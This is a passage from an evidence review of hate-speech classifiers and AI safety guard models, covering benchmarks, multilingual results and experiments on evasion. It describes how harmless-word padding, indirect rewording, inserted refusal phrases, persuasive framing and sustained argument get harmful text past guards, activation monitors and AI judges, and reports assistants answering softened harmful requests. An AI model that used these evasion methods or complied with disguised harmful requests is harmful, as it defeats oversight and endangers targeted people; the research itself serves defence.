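|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 60.7% | 52.7% | 0.43* |
| Toxicity classifier | 42.1% | 51.8% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 15.0% | 41.3% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 8.6% | 26.2% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard | 0.7% | 60.7% | 0.87 |

*Balanced accuracy, since the list produces no score.

PolyGuard missed only one of the 140 English statements but flagged three in five harmless sentences. The larger Qwen3Guard missed twelve statements and wrongly flagged less than half as many harmless sentences. Their AUCs are similar, so much of the difference comes from their thresholds for flagging text. The newer systems aren't uniformly better than older ones at finding implicit hate. In 2020, Perspective missed 15% of the English statements, the same share as the small Qwen3Guard.

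To judge whether an AUC was good enough, Sabadin and colleagues compared it with the performance of the native-speaking annotators who had labelled the same sentences when the two test suites were made. They measured each annotator's balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful sentences and their accuracy on harmless ones. For someone who only answers yes or no, this equals the AUC. The comparison favours the software because its AUC reflects its whole ranking of the sentences, not just its performance at one threshold.

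A system fell short in a language if its AUC was reliably lower than the annotators' balanced accuracy. To test this, the researchers repeatedly resampled the templates and required the whole 95% interval for the difference to favour the annotators. Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 fell short, by 6 to 55 percentage points.

| Language | Missed by larger Qwen3Guard | Missed by PolyGuard | AUC, larger Qwen3Guard | AUC, PolyGuard | Annotators |
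|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6% | 0.7% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Dutch | 10.0% | 2.1% | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Italian | 11.4% | 1.4% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Portuguese | 12.3% | 3.6% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Spanish | 9.3% | 4.3% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| French | 12.1% | 5.0% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Mandarin | 24.3% | 5.7% | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| German | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
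| Polish | 18.6% | 2.9% | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 63.4% | 15.9% | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 77.1% | 40.0% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Three of the four combinations of model and language that didn't fall short of the human annotators are the guard models in French. The French annotators set a low standard, labelling 55% of the harmless sentences hateful. The fourth is PolyGuard in Dutch, where the shortfall was just small enough to be due to chance.

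The guard models did worst in Arabic and Hindi, where making Qwen3Guard larger barely helped. Average AUC across the other nine languages rose from 0.65 for the small version to 0.81 for the larger one. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54, little better than guessing. The larger version missed more hate in both languages. In Arabic, its miss rate rose from 50% to 63% while its false-positive rate fell from 43% to 29%. It had mostly become less likely to flag sentences, without getting much better at telling hateful ones from harmless ones.

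False positive rates alone are misleading for Hindi. The keyword list's Hindi entries are in Devanagari script, but the test sentences are in Latin letters, so the list flagged no harmless sentences and missed all the hateful ones. The guard models also flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language. In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged 69% of harmless sentences, its highest rate in any language, and missed more hate than in any other language except Hindi.

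Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five systems decide "largely on form", meaning they respond to wording more than to what a message does. This fits the keyword list well, since the list caught implicit hate mainly through group names such as "gay" and "black", which also caused its false positives. The conclusion is less certain for the guard models, because a system that barely understands romanised Hindi would also score near chance. The hateful and harmless sentences weren't matched pairs either, so differences in topic or phrasing could have affected the scores.

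The researchers acknowledge that they used the guard models outside their intended task. PolyGuard, for example, received each sentence as a request to an AI assistant, with an empty reply. The researchers tested only one version of each system. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so the trained systems may have learned from its sentences, which would inflate their scores. The eleven languages do not include those with the least training data, on which performance might be even worse. The implicit statements in each language come from only about 20 templates, so the estimated differences between languages are less precise than they would be with 140 independent sentences.

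The authors have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Sabadin founded and runs Tuteliq, which develops software to detect harmful behaviour in conversations, and the other two authors work with the company. The paper does not test any Tuteliq product. It uses public test sentences, and the authors released their code and individual results, so others can check the figures.

### Benevolent sexism and condescension

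Implicit hate such as "[group] belong in a zoo" contains no slur but is still contemptuous. Benevolent sexism is closer to virtue language because it praises women in ways that restrict them. A direct test could compare "women are too stupid for Parliament" with "women are too pure for Parliament", which also excludes women but doesn't insult them.

The available evidence on how often classifiers miss benevolent sexism is indirect. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (2025) reports earlier findings that people, especially men, recognise hostile sexism more easily, while women are more attuned to subtler forms. It also cites research in which computer systems often relied on words associated with overt sexism and missed subtler kinds. These findings suggest that classifiers miss benevolent sexism more often than hostile sexism, but don't show how much more often. The miss rate from the study of British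 parliamentary debates doesn't show this either, because it combines the two kinds.

HateCheck can't fill the gap because its templates have to work for any of seven groups, and "[group] are too pure for politics" makes little sense when said of immigrants or disabled people. Röttger and colleagues suggest adding tests for group-specific hate, such as misogynistic tropes. But some classifiers had trouble even with generic sentences about women. One of the BERT models classified only 35% of them correctly, compared with 69–74% for the other groups, so subtle wording doesn't explain every failure on sexism.

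Condescension can also sound kind. "These poor people need us to decide for them" expresses concern while denying that they can run their own lives. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation in 28 languages in which language models struggled to recognise subtle harms such as microaggressions, the everyday slights against members of a group. That category is broader than condescension and includes remarks that don't sound kind.

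### Why a system misses such text

A system may miss harmful text because it has learned to look for particular words that the text doesn't contain. The keyword list's failure in Hindi is the clearest example. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) suggests that more training data doesn't always solve this problem. Its researchers used GPT models to write new test messages, many of them hateful without slurs or profanity, and tried them on a detector with further training on ToxiGen, a large collection of implicit hate. Learning to recognise the hate in that collection did not guarantee good results on the new messages.

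Sometimes the system interprets the text correctly, but its rules don't cover the content. This may be true of the Gab post about migrants, which isn't rude. To check whether the rules are the problem, a tester can add one that covers the content and run the system again.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets. They compared prompts with no definition of antisemitism, a short definition, and the definition with examples. The short definition made little difference to most models or made them slightly worse. Adding the examples helped most of them.

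A prompt that guided the models through specific questions helped more. The most useful questions were whether the author was being sarcastic or critical, whether the post promoted antisemitism or raised awareness of it, and whether its overall stance towards Jews was favourable. The best F1 score was still only 0.66. The models wrongly flagged news reports, quotations and a typo of "likes" that spelled a slur. A clear rule therefore helps little if the model can't identify what the author is doing.

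A miss can also reflect disagreement about the correct answer. In the WhatsApp study, the annotators' agreement was 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If each annotator marked about a quarter of the messages as fear speech, a second annotator would have marked only about half of the messages that the first did. A classifier that exactly copied one careful annotator would therefore appear to miss about half of what another had marked. Majority voting makes the labels more reliable, but the classifier's answers are still scored as right or wrong on messages that split the annotators two to one. Agreement in the Gab study was similar, at 0.30 or 0.34 depending on the measure.

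Röttger and colleagues largely avoided this problem by leaving out types of content, such as humour, where people disagree about what is hateful. They also removed sentences their annotators disagreed on, along with others from the same templates. Agreement was 0.93, so a classifier that misses a HateCheck case has almost certainly made a mistake. But people would disagree about a polite appeal to protect the neighbourhood from newcomers, so a benchmark made this way is unlikely to include one.

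### Virtue words in these benchmarks

None of HateCheck's 29 types of test covers virtue language. Röttger and colleagues' examples of hateful sentences express contempt, disgust or threats, not praise for loyalty, duty or purity. Approving words appear in the harmless examples, such as "[group] are great". A classifier could therefore do well on these by treating praise as a sign that a text is safe, and could then miss harmful text that uses virtue language.

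One type of test comes close to moralised framing by expressing a threat as something people ought to do, as in "We should get rid of [group] once and for all." Perspective caught every such sentence and every direct threat, such as "I am going to shoot the next [group] I see." The two BERT models caught 91% and 84% of the "should" sentences, compared with 87% and 76% of the direct threats. The word "should" evidently did not make the threats harder to detect, but both kinds of sentence are blunt, and they differ in more than that one word.

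Some fear speech in real posts appeals to virtue. The WhatsApp message about Iran challenges its readers to show "how many Hindus are united today", and one of the Gab posts demands "PROTECTION" from young Black men. Gerard and colleagues found that Gab posts describing a group as a physical threat were associated most strongly with the language of care, while posts describing a threat to culture were associated most strongly with the language of equality and loyalty. But their labels don't separate virtue from vice, and neither their figures nor the toxicity scores show whether a fear post that praises protection is harder to detect than one that doesn't.

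## Experiments that change the wording and keep the harm

A benchmark can show that a classifier misses more implicit hate than explicit hate, but not why, because the two sets of sentences also differ in vocabulary, subject and perhaps severity. An experiment can narrow down the cause by rewording one harmful text and giving both versions to the same system. If the harm stays the same and the verdict changes, the new wording caused the change.

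Researchers have reworded harmful text using unrelated harmless words, indirect phrasing, refusal phrases and persuasive arguments. None of their experiments added virtue words without changing anything else, and none completed the four-cell comparison for moral wording. The experiments do reveal shortcuts in how safety systems judge text, some of which could also affect how they judge harmful text that praises duty or care.

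### Harmless words that dilute a hateful text

An early experiment made hateful texts harder to detect by adding harmless words. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, rebuilt seven hate speech classifiers from earlier research and padded each hateful test text by adding 10 to 50 unrelated words to the end of it. They took the words from either a list of common English words or the harmless part of the classifier's own training data. The table gives four of the seven classifiers' F1 scores for the hateful class. The last column shows the score on padded texts after the team retrained the classifier with padded examples.

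| Classifier | Original texts | Common words added | Words from harmless texts added | Words from harmless texts, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character-based, Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Neural network, racist and sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Neural network, tweets on refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Word-based, three classes of tweet | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

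Each text still contained all of its hateful content, so a human reader would have judged it as before. The classifiers failed because they decided by "prevalence" instead of "presence", as Gröndahl and colleagues put it. One hateful sentence makes a post hateful whatever else it contains, but a classifier that scores the whole text can let harmless material outweigh that sentence. Aalto University's *How to evade hate speech filters with "love"* (2019), a summary for general readers, argues that more complex models won't solve this, because the problem lies in treating detection as a choice between two classes. Retraining nevertheless restored most of the lost performance in every case except the three-class model, which the padding had barely affected. Most of that model's non-hateful training texts were offensive, so ordinary words weren't a sign that a text was non-hateful.

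Despite the paper's title, the experiment doesn't show that kind or positive words lower hate scores. Common words with no positive meaning worked almost as well on some of the classifiers. The team tested the word "love" only together with a formatting change that had already disabled the word-based classifiers on its own. The combination cut Perspective's toxicity scores for nine insulting sentences from between 0.88 and 0.99 to 0.37 or less, but this result doesn't show how much of the drop was due to "love".

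Gröndahl and colleagues suggested returning to methods that check only for hateful words. The keyword list that Sabadin and colleagues tested works this way, but it produces many false positives. The padding was unrelated to the message, whereas virtue language is usually part of the argument. A modern model could learn to disregard irrelevant padding and still allow harmful content because the text gives a reason for it.

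### One request at three levels of explicitness

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured a different weakness in current guard models, using requests to AI assistants. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test collections and prepared three versions of each. The indirect version only implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version softens nothing. The original request served as one of the three, and a language model wrote the other two.

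The experiment depends on the three versions asking for the same thing. Two language models checked this for every request. Two people also checked 100 sets, and one judged the intent unchanged in 97 and the other in all 100. They picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88 and 83 sets, but ranked all three versions in the intended order in only 38 and 33, mostly because they found the direct version more explicit than the blunt one. The contrast between indirect wording and the other two is therefore sound, but the one between direct and blunt is weak.

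Karne sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, and counted a request as answered if at least one reply gave the requested help. Gemma answered 340 of the 647 indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

Karne had the answers graded against the original requests to check whether the indirect requests were simply milder ones that the model was right to answer. Gemma always refused 344 requests in blunt wording but answered them in softer wording. For 297 of these, two automatic graders both rated at least one answer harmful. Two people who read a sample of 200 answers rated nearly all of them harmful.

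Karne then gave the same requests to four guard models. Each model's threshold was the score at which it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts from real chats. The last column shows how many of the 344 requests had a wording that the guard model did not flag and Gemma answered.

| Guard | Indirect requests flagged | Direct | Blunt | Missed, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 321 |
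| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 153 |

Every guard flagged more as the wording became blunter. Length doesn't explain this, since the indirect versions were the longest, followed by the blunt ones and then the direct ones. The results for gpt-oss-safeguard are the least certain. Between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed from one run to the next, so Karne used the majority verdict from three runs. The model also applied a policy based on Llama Guard's categories, and a policy with a rule about implied aims might have given different results.

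Much of the problem lies in the thresholds. WildGuard's AUC on indirect requests was 0.96, so it ranked most of them above ordinary prompts, yet it flagged only 54%. When Karne let it flag 10% of ordinary prompts instead of 1%, its misses fell from 177 to 39. With the same change, Llama Guard 3's misses fell much less, from 321 to 272. These AUCs also overstate how well the guards recognize harm, because they compare harmful requests with ordinary chat prompts, and harmless requests in the same indirect style would be harder to tell apart from harmful ones.

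The guards were weakest on the requests that Gemma was willing to answer. Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused and only 4% of those it answered. The figures for gpt-oss-safeguard were 63% and 55%. A guard adds nothing by catching a request that the assistant would have refused anyway, so overall recall overstates a guard's usefulness. The refused requests could be more severe than the answered ones, but the gap appeared in all eight categories of harm when Karne pooled the guards. Gemma answered half of the 130 indirect requests in the hate and harassment category. A second assistant, Qwen3-32B, gave similar results, answering 482 of the indirect requests and 27 of the blunt ones.

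Adding monitors didn't solve the problem. Karne tested three that read Gemma's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. They caught 21% to 24% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. Of the 21 pairs of monitors, only one beat the best single monitor at the same overall false-positive rate. That pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard with their scores averaged, missed 133 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for the best single monitor.

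Karne's rewrites changed more than explicitness. The instructions allowed the indirect versions to use a hypothetical or fictional setting or an innocent-sounding purpose, and the blunt versions to state malice or illegality openly. Some of the effect may therefore come from the claimed purpose. The rewrites also did not test virtue words. If explicitness is what matters, a guard should easily flag "it is our duty to drive the shopkeeper out", which uses moral language but states the harm plainly. It should more often miss an appeal to honour that never mentions the shopkeeper.

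### Changing a guard's activations without changing the text

Karne also tried to change the guard's verdict without changing any words. The experiment used Qwen3Guard and half of the requests to find how its activations shift, on average, between the indirect and the blunt version of a request. Karne then added this shift to the activations for indirect requests from the other half that Gemma had answered:

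h′ = h + α · s · e

Here h is the original activation, e is the direction of the average shift, s is the shift's average size and α sets the strength of the push. At α = 1, the push is as large as the average difference between an indirect and a blunt version. The table shows the share of these requests that the guard flagged.

| Strength (α) | Explicitness shift | Same, without its "harm" part | Shift learned from harmless prompts | Random direction |
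|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

The random pushes show that not just any disturbance of this size makes the guard flag more. For the fourth column, Karne had 450 harmless prompts rewritten at the same three levels. The shift between their indirect and blunt versions worked nearly as well as the shift learned from harmful requests, so the guard seems to treat bluntness itself as a sign of harm.

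This is one intervention on one guard, and Karne calls it consistent with the other results, not proof of them. Removing a single "harm" direction may leave other information about harm in the shift. The table also covers only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether the same push would make the guard flag harmless ones.

### Retraining a guard on both sides of the label

Better training data might correct a guard that has learned the wrong association. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197, resetting the threshold each time so that the guard flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. The first results column below covers the 105 indirect test requests that Gemma answered. The prompts with alarming words come from XSTest, a set of harmless questions such as how to "kill" a computer process. The persuasion-framed requests are harmful requests from the benchmark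 SORRY-Bench that use evidence, logic, experts, authority or misrepresentation to seem legitimate.

| Training data | Indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with alarming words flagged | Persuasion-framed requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 8% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 12% |
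| Harmful requests at three levels | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 58% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 36% |
| Same, plus hard negatives | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 4% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels, plus matched negatives | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 23% |

After training on harmful requests at all three levels, the guard caught nearly all harmful requests but also flagged 16% of harmless prompts in indirect wording. Most of the indirect wording in its training data was labeled "unsafe", so it had learned to treat the style itself as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests at the same three levels removed almost all of these false positives, and recall was still 89%, up from 24% before retraining.

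The remaining problem was harmless prompts with alarming words, where the false-positive rate rose from 0.4% to 9.4%. The usual remedy is to add hard negatives, which are harmless training examples that resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 from a public benchmark of prompts that assistants tend to refuse without good reason. The false-positive rate fell by only about one percentage point, and recall on persuasion-framed requests dropped from 36% to 4%.

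Karne's explanation is that the guard learned to treat the style of these hard negatives as harmless. They are indirect requests on sensitive subjects, all labelled safe, and persuasive harmful requests have the same style. The guard still caught 91% of the plain indirect requests, for which the training data also contained harmful examples, but lost the persuasive ones, for which there were no such examples. When Karne added the same hard negatives to a guard that had seen harmful requests only in their original wording, recall on indirect requests fell from 42% to 4%, and the guard caught no persuasion-framed requests.

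A more careful repair added "matched negatives", harmless requests with alarming words, again written at three levels of explicitness. It also penalised the guard during training when its scores on harmless text moved away from their original values. These additions halved the false positive rate on harmless requests with alarming words to 4.8%, but lowered recall on persuasion-framed requests by 13 percentage points.

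The method also worked on Llama Guard 3, but with more false positives. Training on both sides raised its recall on indirect requests from 5% to 91%, but it then flagged 30% of the harmless prompts with alarming words. The matched negatives and the penalty reduced this to 13%. All of Karne's requests were single messages in English, so neither result shows how a retrained guard would handle long conversations or other languages.

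### Refusal phrases in harmful replies

Guards that check an assistant's replies can learn to treat a refusal as a sign that the reply is safe. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) begins with the training data of two guard families. Developers often build such data by collecting safe replies from an assistant that refuses harmful requests and harmful replies from one without safety training. As a result, hardly any training example contains both a refusal and harmful content.

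| Replies to harmful prompts | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labelled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| No refusal, labelled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| No refusal, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

A guard trained on these labels could learn to treat a refusal phrase as a sign that a reply is safe, even when the reply still gives the harmful help. Feng and colleagues tested nine guards by inserting refusal phrases into harmful replies without changing anything else. They tried three phrases and counted a failure whenever at least one changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless.

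For comparison, Feng and colleagues inserted three control phrases: an announcement that the requested information follows, a remark that the topic involves safety considerations, and a fact about the capital of France. The table shows the failure rates on 282 harmful replies when the phrase came at the start. They didn't repair the two Nemotron guards, which needed little repair.

| Guard | Refusal phrases | Control phrases | Refusal phrases, after repair |
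|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% | – |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% | – |

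WildGuard caught 67% of these replies before a refusal phrase was added. It would have caught only 30% if each reply had contained whichever of the three phrases worked best on it. The control phrases changed almost none of its verdicts, so the drop came from the refusal, not from adding a sentence. For the larger Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard models, the gap between refusal and control phrases was only about two percentage points. The refusal phrases also worked in the middle and at the end of a reply. On a second test set, WildGuard's failure rate reached 59% when the phrase came at the end.

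The two families trained on the audited data, WildGuard and GuardReasoner, include the two most vulnerable guards. The least vulnerable, the Nemotron guards, were trained on Aegis2 data. Its developers had added 5,200 safe replies that refuse and also explain a danger or offer other help. This fits the explanation that the labels caused the shortcut, but the comparison isn't controlled, because the families also differ in their underlying models and the rest of their training. Retraining one model separately on each kind of data would be a stronger test.

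In many cases, the guards called a reply harmless while still labelling it as compliance, so mistaking the whole reply for a refusal explains only some of the errors. Feng and colleagues could check this because five of the guards also label whether a reply is a refusal. When a phrase changed WildGuard's verdict to harmless, it also changed the refusal label in 62% of cases. For the larger Qwen3Guard, this happened in only 19%.

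Feng and colleagues repaired each model without retraining the whole guard. They searched its attention heads (which combine information from different words) and individual neurons for the ones that produced the shortcut. They used up to 300 examples in which a refusal phrase had changed the verdict, and 150 ordinary examples on which the guard's behaviour had to stay the same. A training procedure sorted the components into a set that reproduced the guard's normal answers and a small set that reproduced the mistakes. The researchers then permanently disabled the small set, which made up 0.7% to 8.6% of the components.

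Across the seven repaired guards, the average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. It also fell for phrases in the middle and at the end of replies, although the procedure had used only phrases at the start. The guards still recognised genuine refusals almost as well as before. The choice of components mattered, however. Disabling only neurons in WildGuard removed the shortcut but lowered the F1 score for ordinary harmful replies from 75.9 to 41.6 out of 100.

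Feng and colleagues say the repair broadly preserved normal performance, because the average F1 score fell by only 0.3 points on this test set. But F1 can stay nearly level while false positives rise, if recall rises too. Judging by the published scores, the number of harmless replies that the small Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged rose from about 79 to about 168 out of 1,406 after the repair. The guard had become more likely to flag replies in general, which accounts for some of its apparent improvement.

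Virtue words could become a similar shortcut if they appear mainly in harmless texts in the training data. The Brazilian comments that Vargas and colleagues labelled "hateful", for example, contain very little praise of loyalty or care. Whether a classifier trained on the full dataset treats praise as a sign of safety depends on how common praise is among the harmless comments and on whether anything else in the data corrects the association. An audit like Feng and colleagues' could count the praise directly, but they counted only refusals.

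### Persuasive arguments around a harmful request

Persuasion is closer to moralised framing because it gives the reader a reason to accept a request. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested 15 open models on 2,248 reworded requests, 750 of which surrounded a harmful request with a legitimising argument. The typical model refused 5% of these, compared with 65% of harmful requests with surface changes such as slang, dialect or misspelling.

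Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, so a refusal rate of 5% doesn't mean that the models gave harmful help the other 95% of the time. They then had another language model read a sample of the replies. Of 45 replies to persuasion-framed requests that contained none of the listed phrases, only four gave harmful help, and most of the rest were partial or sanitised answers or refusals in other words. The method also erred in the opposite direction, since only 17 of 39 replies counted as refusals actually were refusals. Persuasion clearly changed how the models replied, but these labels greatly exaggerate how often it led to harmful help.

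Mishra and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model's activations reveal that a request is harmful even when the model goes along with it. One monitor that checks for this, Latent Guard, compares the activations for a new request with those for known harmful and harmless requests. They tested it at the end of the request and just before the reply begins. They set its threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless requests as the model itself refused, typically 4.5%.

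| Method | Harmful reworded requests caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard at the end of the request | 23% |
| Latent Guard just before the reply | 44% |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |

The reading just before the reply mostly reflects the model's own decision, although it seems the better monitor. When two models disagreed about whether to refuse the same request, this reading tended to match each model's choice. It can't serve as an independent check, because an argument that persuades the model will usually lower the monitor's score too. The reading at the end of the request depended far less on the decision, but it performed no better than counting words.

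Karne attributes both detection and refusal to explicit wording. Mishra and colleagues think this explanation fits the reading taken at the end of the request but not the one taken just before the reply.

Persuasive framing lowered Latent Guard's AUC at the end of the request in all 15 models, even with more training data. A monitor with a different design avoided this loss once it had 2,000 training examples of each class. This was the one clear advantage of monitors that read activations over classifiers that read only the text. But when the researchers set that monitor's threshold using only harmless requests with alarming words, it flagged 59% of harmless requests written like attempts to get around an assistant's rules.

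Llama Guard 3 flagged only 11% of the persuasion-framed requests whose plain versions it had flagged. Yet its AUC fell by at most 0.03, so it still scored the framed requests as more harmful than most harmless ones. Mishra and colleagues conclude that its weakness under persuasion comes from the threshold for flagging a request. But their test set has no harmless requests with the same persuasive framing. If such requests also score just below the threshold, lowering it would flag them too.

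The study also doesn't show what moral appeals would do. Its persuasive versions changed the reasons for granting a request and added a lot of text. An expert's endorsement is a reason to comply, but it doesn't praise loyalty, care or duty.

### Pressure on the judge

Arguments can also change a verdict when the text being judged stays the same. Meta's *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine language models as judges on 14 tasks, including deciding whether a text was unsafe or toxic. After each verdict, the researchers either repeated the question in an equivalent form or challenged the answer. The challenges expressed doubt, offered a counterargument, cited an expert or falsely claimed that other reviewers disagreed. In the hardest condition, another language model spent up to ten turns trying to argue the judge out of its verdict.

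Repetition and other trivial changes altered between 2% and 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Scripted pressure over several turns altered between 25% and 71%, and the adaptive persuader altered between 62% and 91%. Stability under repetition poorly predicted stability under pressure. Claude 4.6 Opus changed the fewest verdicts when the researchers only repeated the question, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure.

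Pressure was a poor way to correct mistakes. On tasks with a known answer, between 56% and 63% of the verdict changes under scripted pressure moved away from the correct label, as did 70% under the adaptive persuader. False arguments may still be no more persuasive than true ones, because if a judge starts out right on 65% of items and changes its yes-or-no verdicts at random, 65% of the changes will be for the worse.

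The rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary material, because the researchers chose borderline items. On an unselected sample for one safety task, scripted pressure changed verdicts 5 to 13 percentage points less often, but the adaptive persuader was about as effective as it was on the borderline items. The study has no human comparison, so it can't show whether people would resist longer.

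Most moderation systems give one verdict and receive no objections, so only the repetition test applies to them directly. The other tests matter more if a platform lets users, or software acting for them, argue an appeal with an AI judge. None of the scripted challenges used a moral argument, such as a claim that compassion required a different verdict. Disagreement among the nine judges before any pressure began was the best predictor of an unstable verdict, so a platform could use it to choose which appeals to send to a person.

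## Audits of harmless moral speech that gets flagged

A mother who posts "The man at the till called my son an animal, and everyone just stood there" is reporting an insult and accusing the bystanders of a moral failure. Her post contains a dehumanising word, an accusation and probably some anger. A system that has learned to react to any of these may flag the post as an attack. Several audits have tested for this mistake in posts by people who report harm, condemn it or defend a group. They generally find it but seldom establish which feature triggered the flag.

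### Reports of racism

Research published in 2024 on real posts from a neighbourhood social network found that moderation software disproportionately flagged posts as toxic when users described being the target of racism. This was true of five widely used algorithms from major platforms, including language models that were recent at the time. Human users also disproportionately flagged these posts for removal.

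Companies train classifiers on people's judgements, so the software may have learned part of this tendency from people. The human result also means that having a person review flagged posts won't necessarily correct the software's mistakes.

In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who only witnessed such a post being suppressed viewed the community and their own place in it more negatively. A false-positive rate counts a wrongly removed post as one error, however many people notice the removal.

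The researchers also tried reframing the guidelines people consult when deciding what to flag, which made participants across the political spectrum less likely to silence such posts. A language model might not respond to a reworded policy in the same way.

Other researchers asked people about content they had lost to moderation. Black participants were more likely to report losing posts about racism or racial justice, and trans participants were more likely to report losing posts about being trans or queer, or posts that criticised a dominant group. Conservatives more often reported removals for misinformation, hate speech or offensive content. These are self-reports, so they can't show how many of the removals were mistakes.

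### Anti-sexist tweets

People who condemn sexism usually name it and sometimes repeat it. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* describes a test of five small open models on 1,343 tweets about women in the British Parliament, posted around political events in 2022. Annotators labelled 112 tweets as sexist, 108 as anti-sexist and 1,123 as neither. A tweet counted as anti-sexist if its author argued for equality between the sexes or challenged discrimination.

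The researchers tried four prompts, from a simple role-play instruction to detailed definitions with examples. The table shows each model's best F1 score, averaged over the three labels, and its accuracy with the same prompt. The last row shows calculated scores for a system that gives every tweet the same label.

| Model | Best average F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.54 | 82% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.51 | 77% |
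| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 53% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.32 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.18 | 56% |
| Always "neither" | 0.30 | 84% |

Mistral clearly did better than a system that ignores the text, Gemma did only slightly better, and Qwen did worse. More detailed instructions helped some models and hurt others. All five models tested are far weaker than current ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what a platform could achieve today.

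One tweet said that many Conservatives were terrified of an MP and that "they've resorted to misogynist slurs". A model labelled it sexist, although it contains no slur and accuses other people of using them. Models made the opposite mistake with a sexual joke that pictured an MP with a whip and ended with "I think you're amazing". They labelled it as neither sexist nor anti-sexist, or even as anti-sexist. The praise may have helped to disguise the joke, though a single example can't establish that.

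The study's conclusion that models frequently mistake anti-sexist speech for sexism is harder to assess than these examples suggest. The scores in the table average three labels, so they don't give the share of anti-sexist tweets that a model called sexist. The models also generally overused the label "sexist". One applied it to a tweet about North Sea oil, so some of the errors on anti-sexist tweets were probably unrelated to their message. Also, 60 of the 108 anti-sexist tweets came from one month, when a newspaper alleged that Angela Rayner had crossed and uncrossed her legs to distract the prime minister. Almost any tweet about that story, on either side, would mention a woman's body or sexism.

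The labels are also questionable. A single annotator labelled each of 833 tweets. Three annotators labelled each of the other 510, and the researchers used the least common answer to preserve minority views. If two annotators called a tweet anti-sexist and the third called it neither, its final label was "neither", and a model that agreed with the majority was marked wrong.

Mistral's uncertainty would have been little help to a platform that wanted to send difficult cases to a person. Its average perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about its own output, was almost the same for tweets the annotators disagreed on as for tweets they agreed on.

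### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes use a slur for that group to express pride or affection. Whether the slur is approving then depends on who is speaking, which may not be clear from the text.

Moderation software wrongly flagged harmless speech well before companies used language models for moderation. Around 2020, Dias Oliva and others found that Jigsaw's Perspective service scored some drag queens as more toxic than white nationalists. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, cite that work as evidence that Perspective systematically over-moderated LGBTQIA+ communities and counterspeech. Jigsaw has since retrained the model, so the comparison applies to an old version, and the service is about to close.

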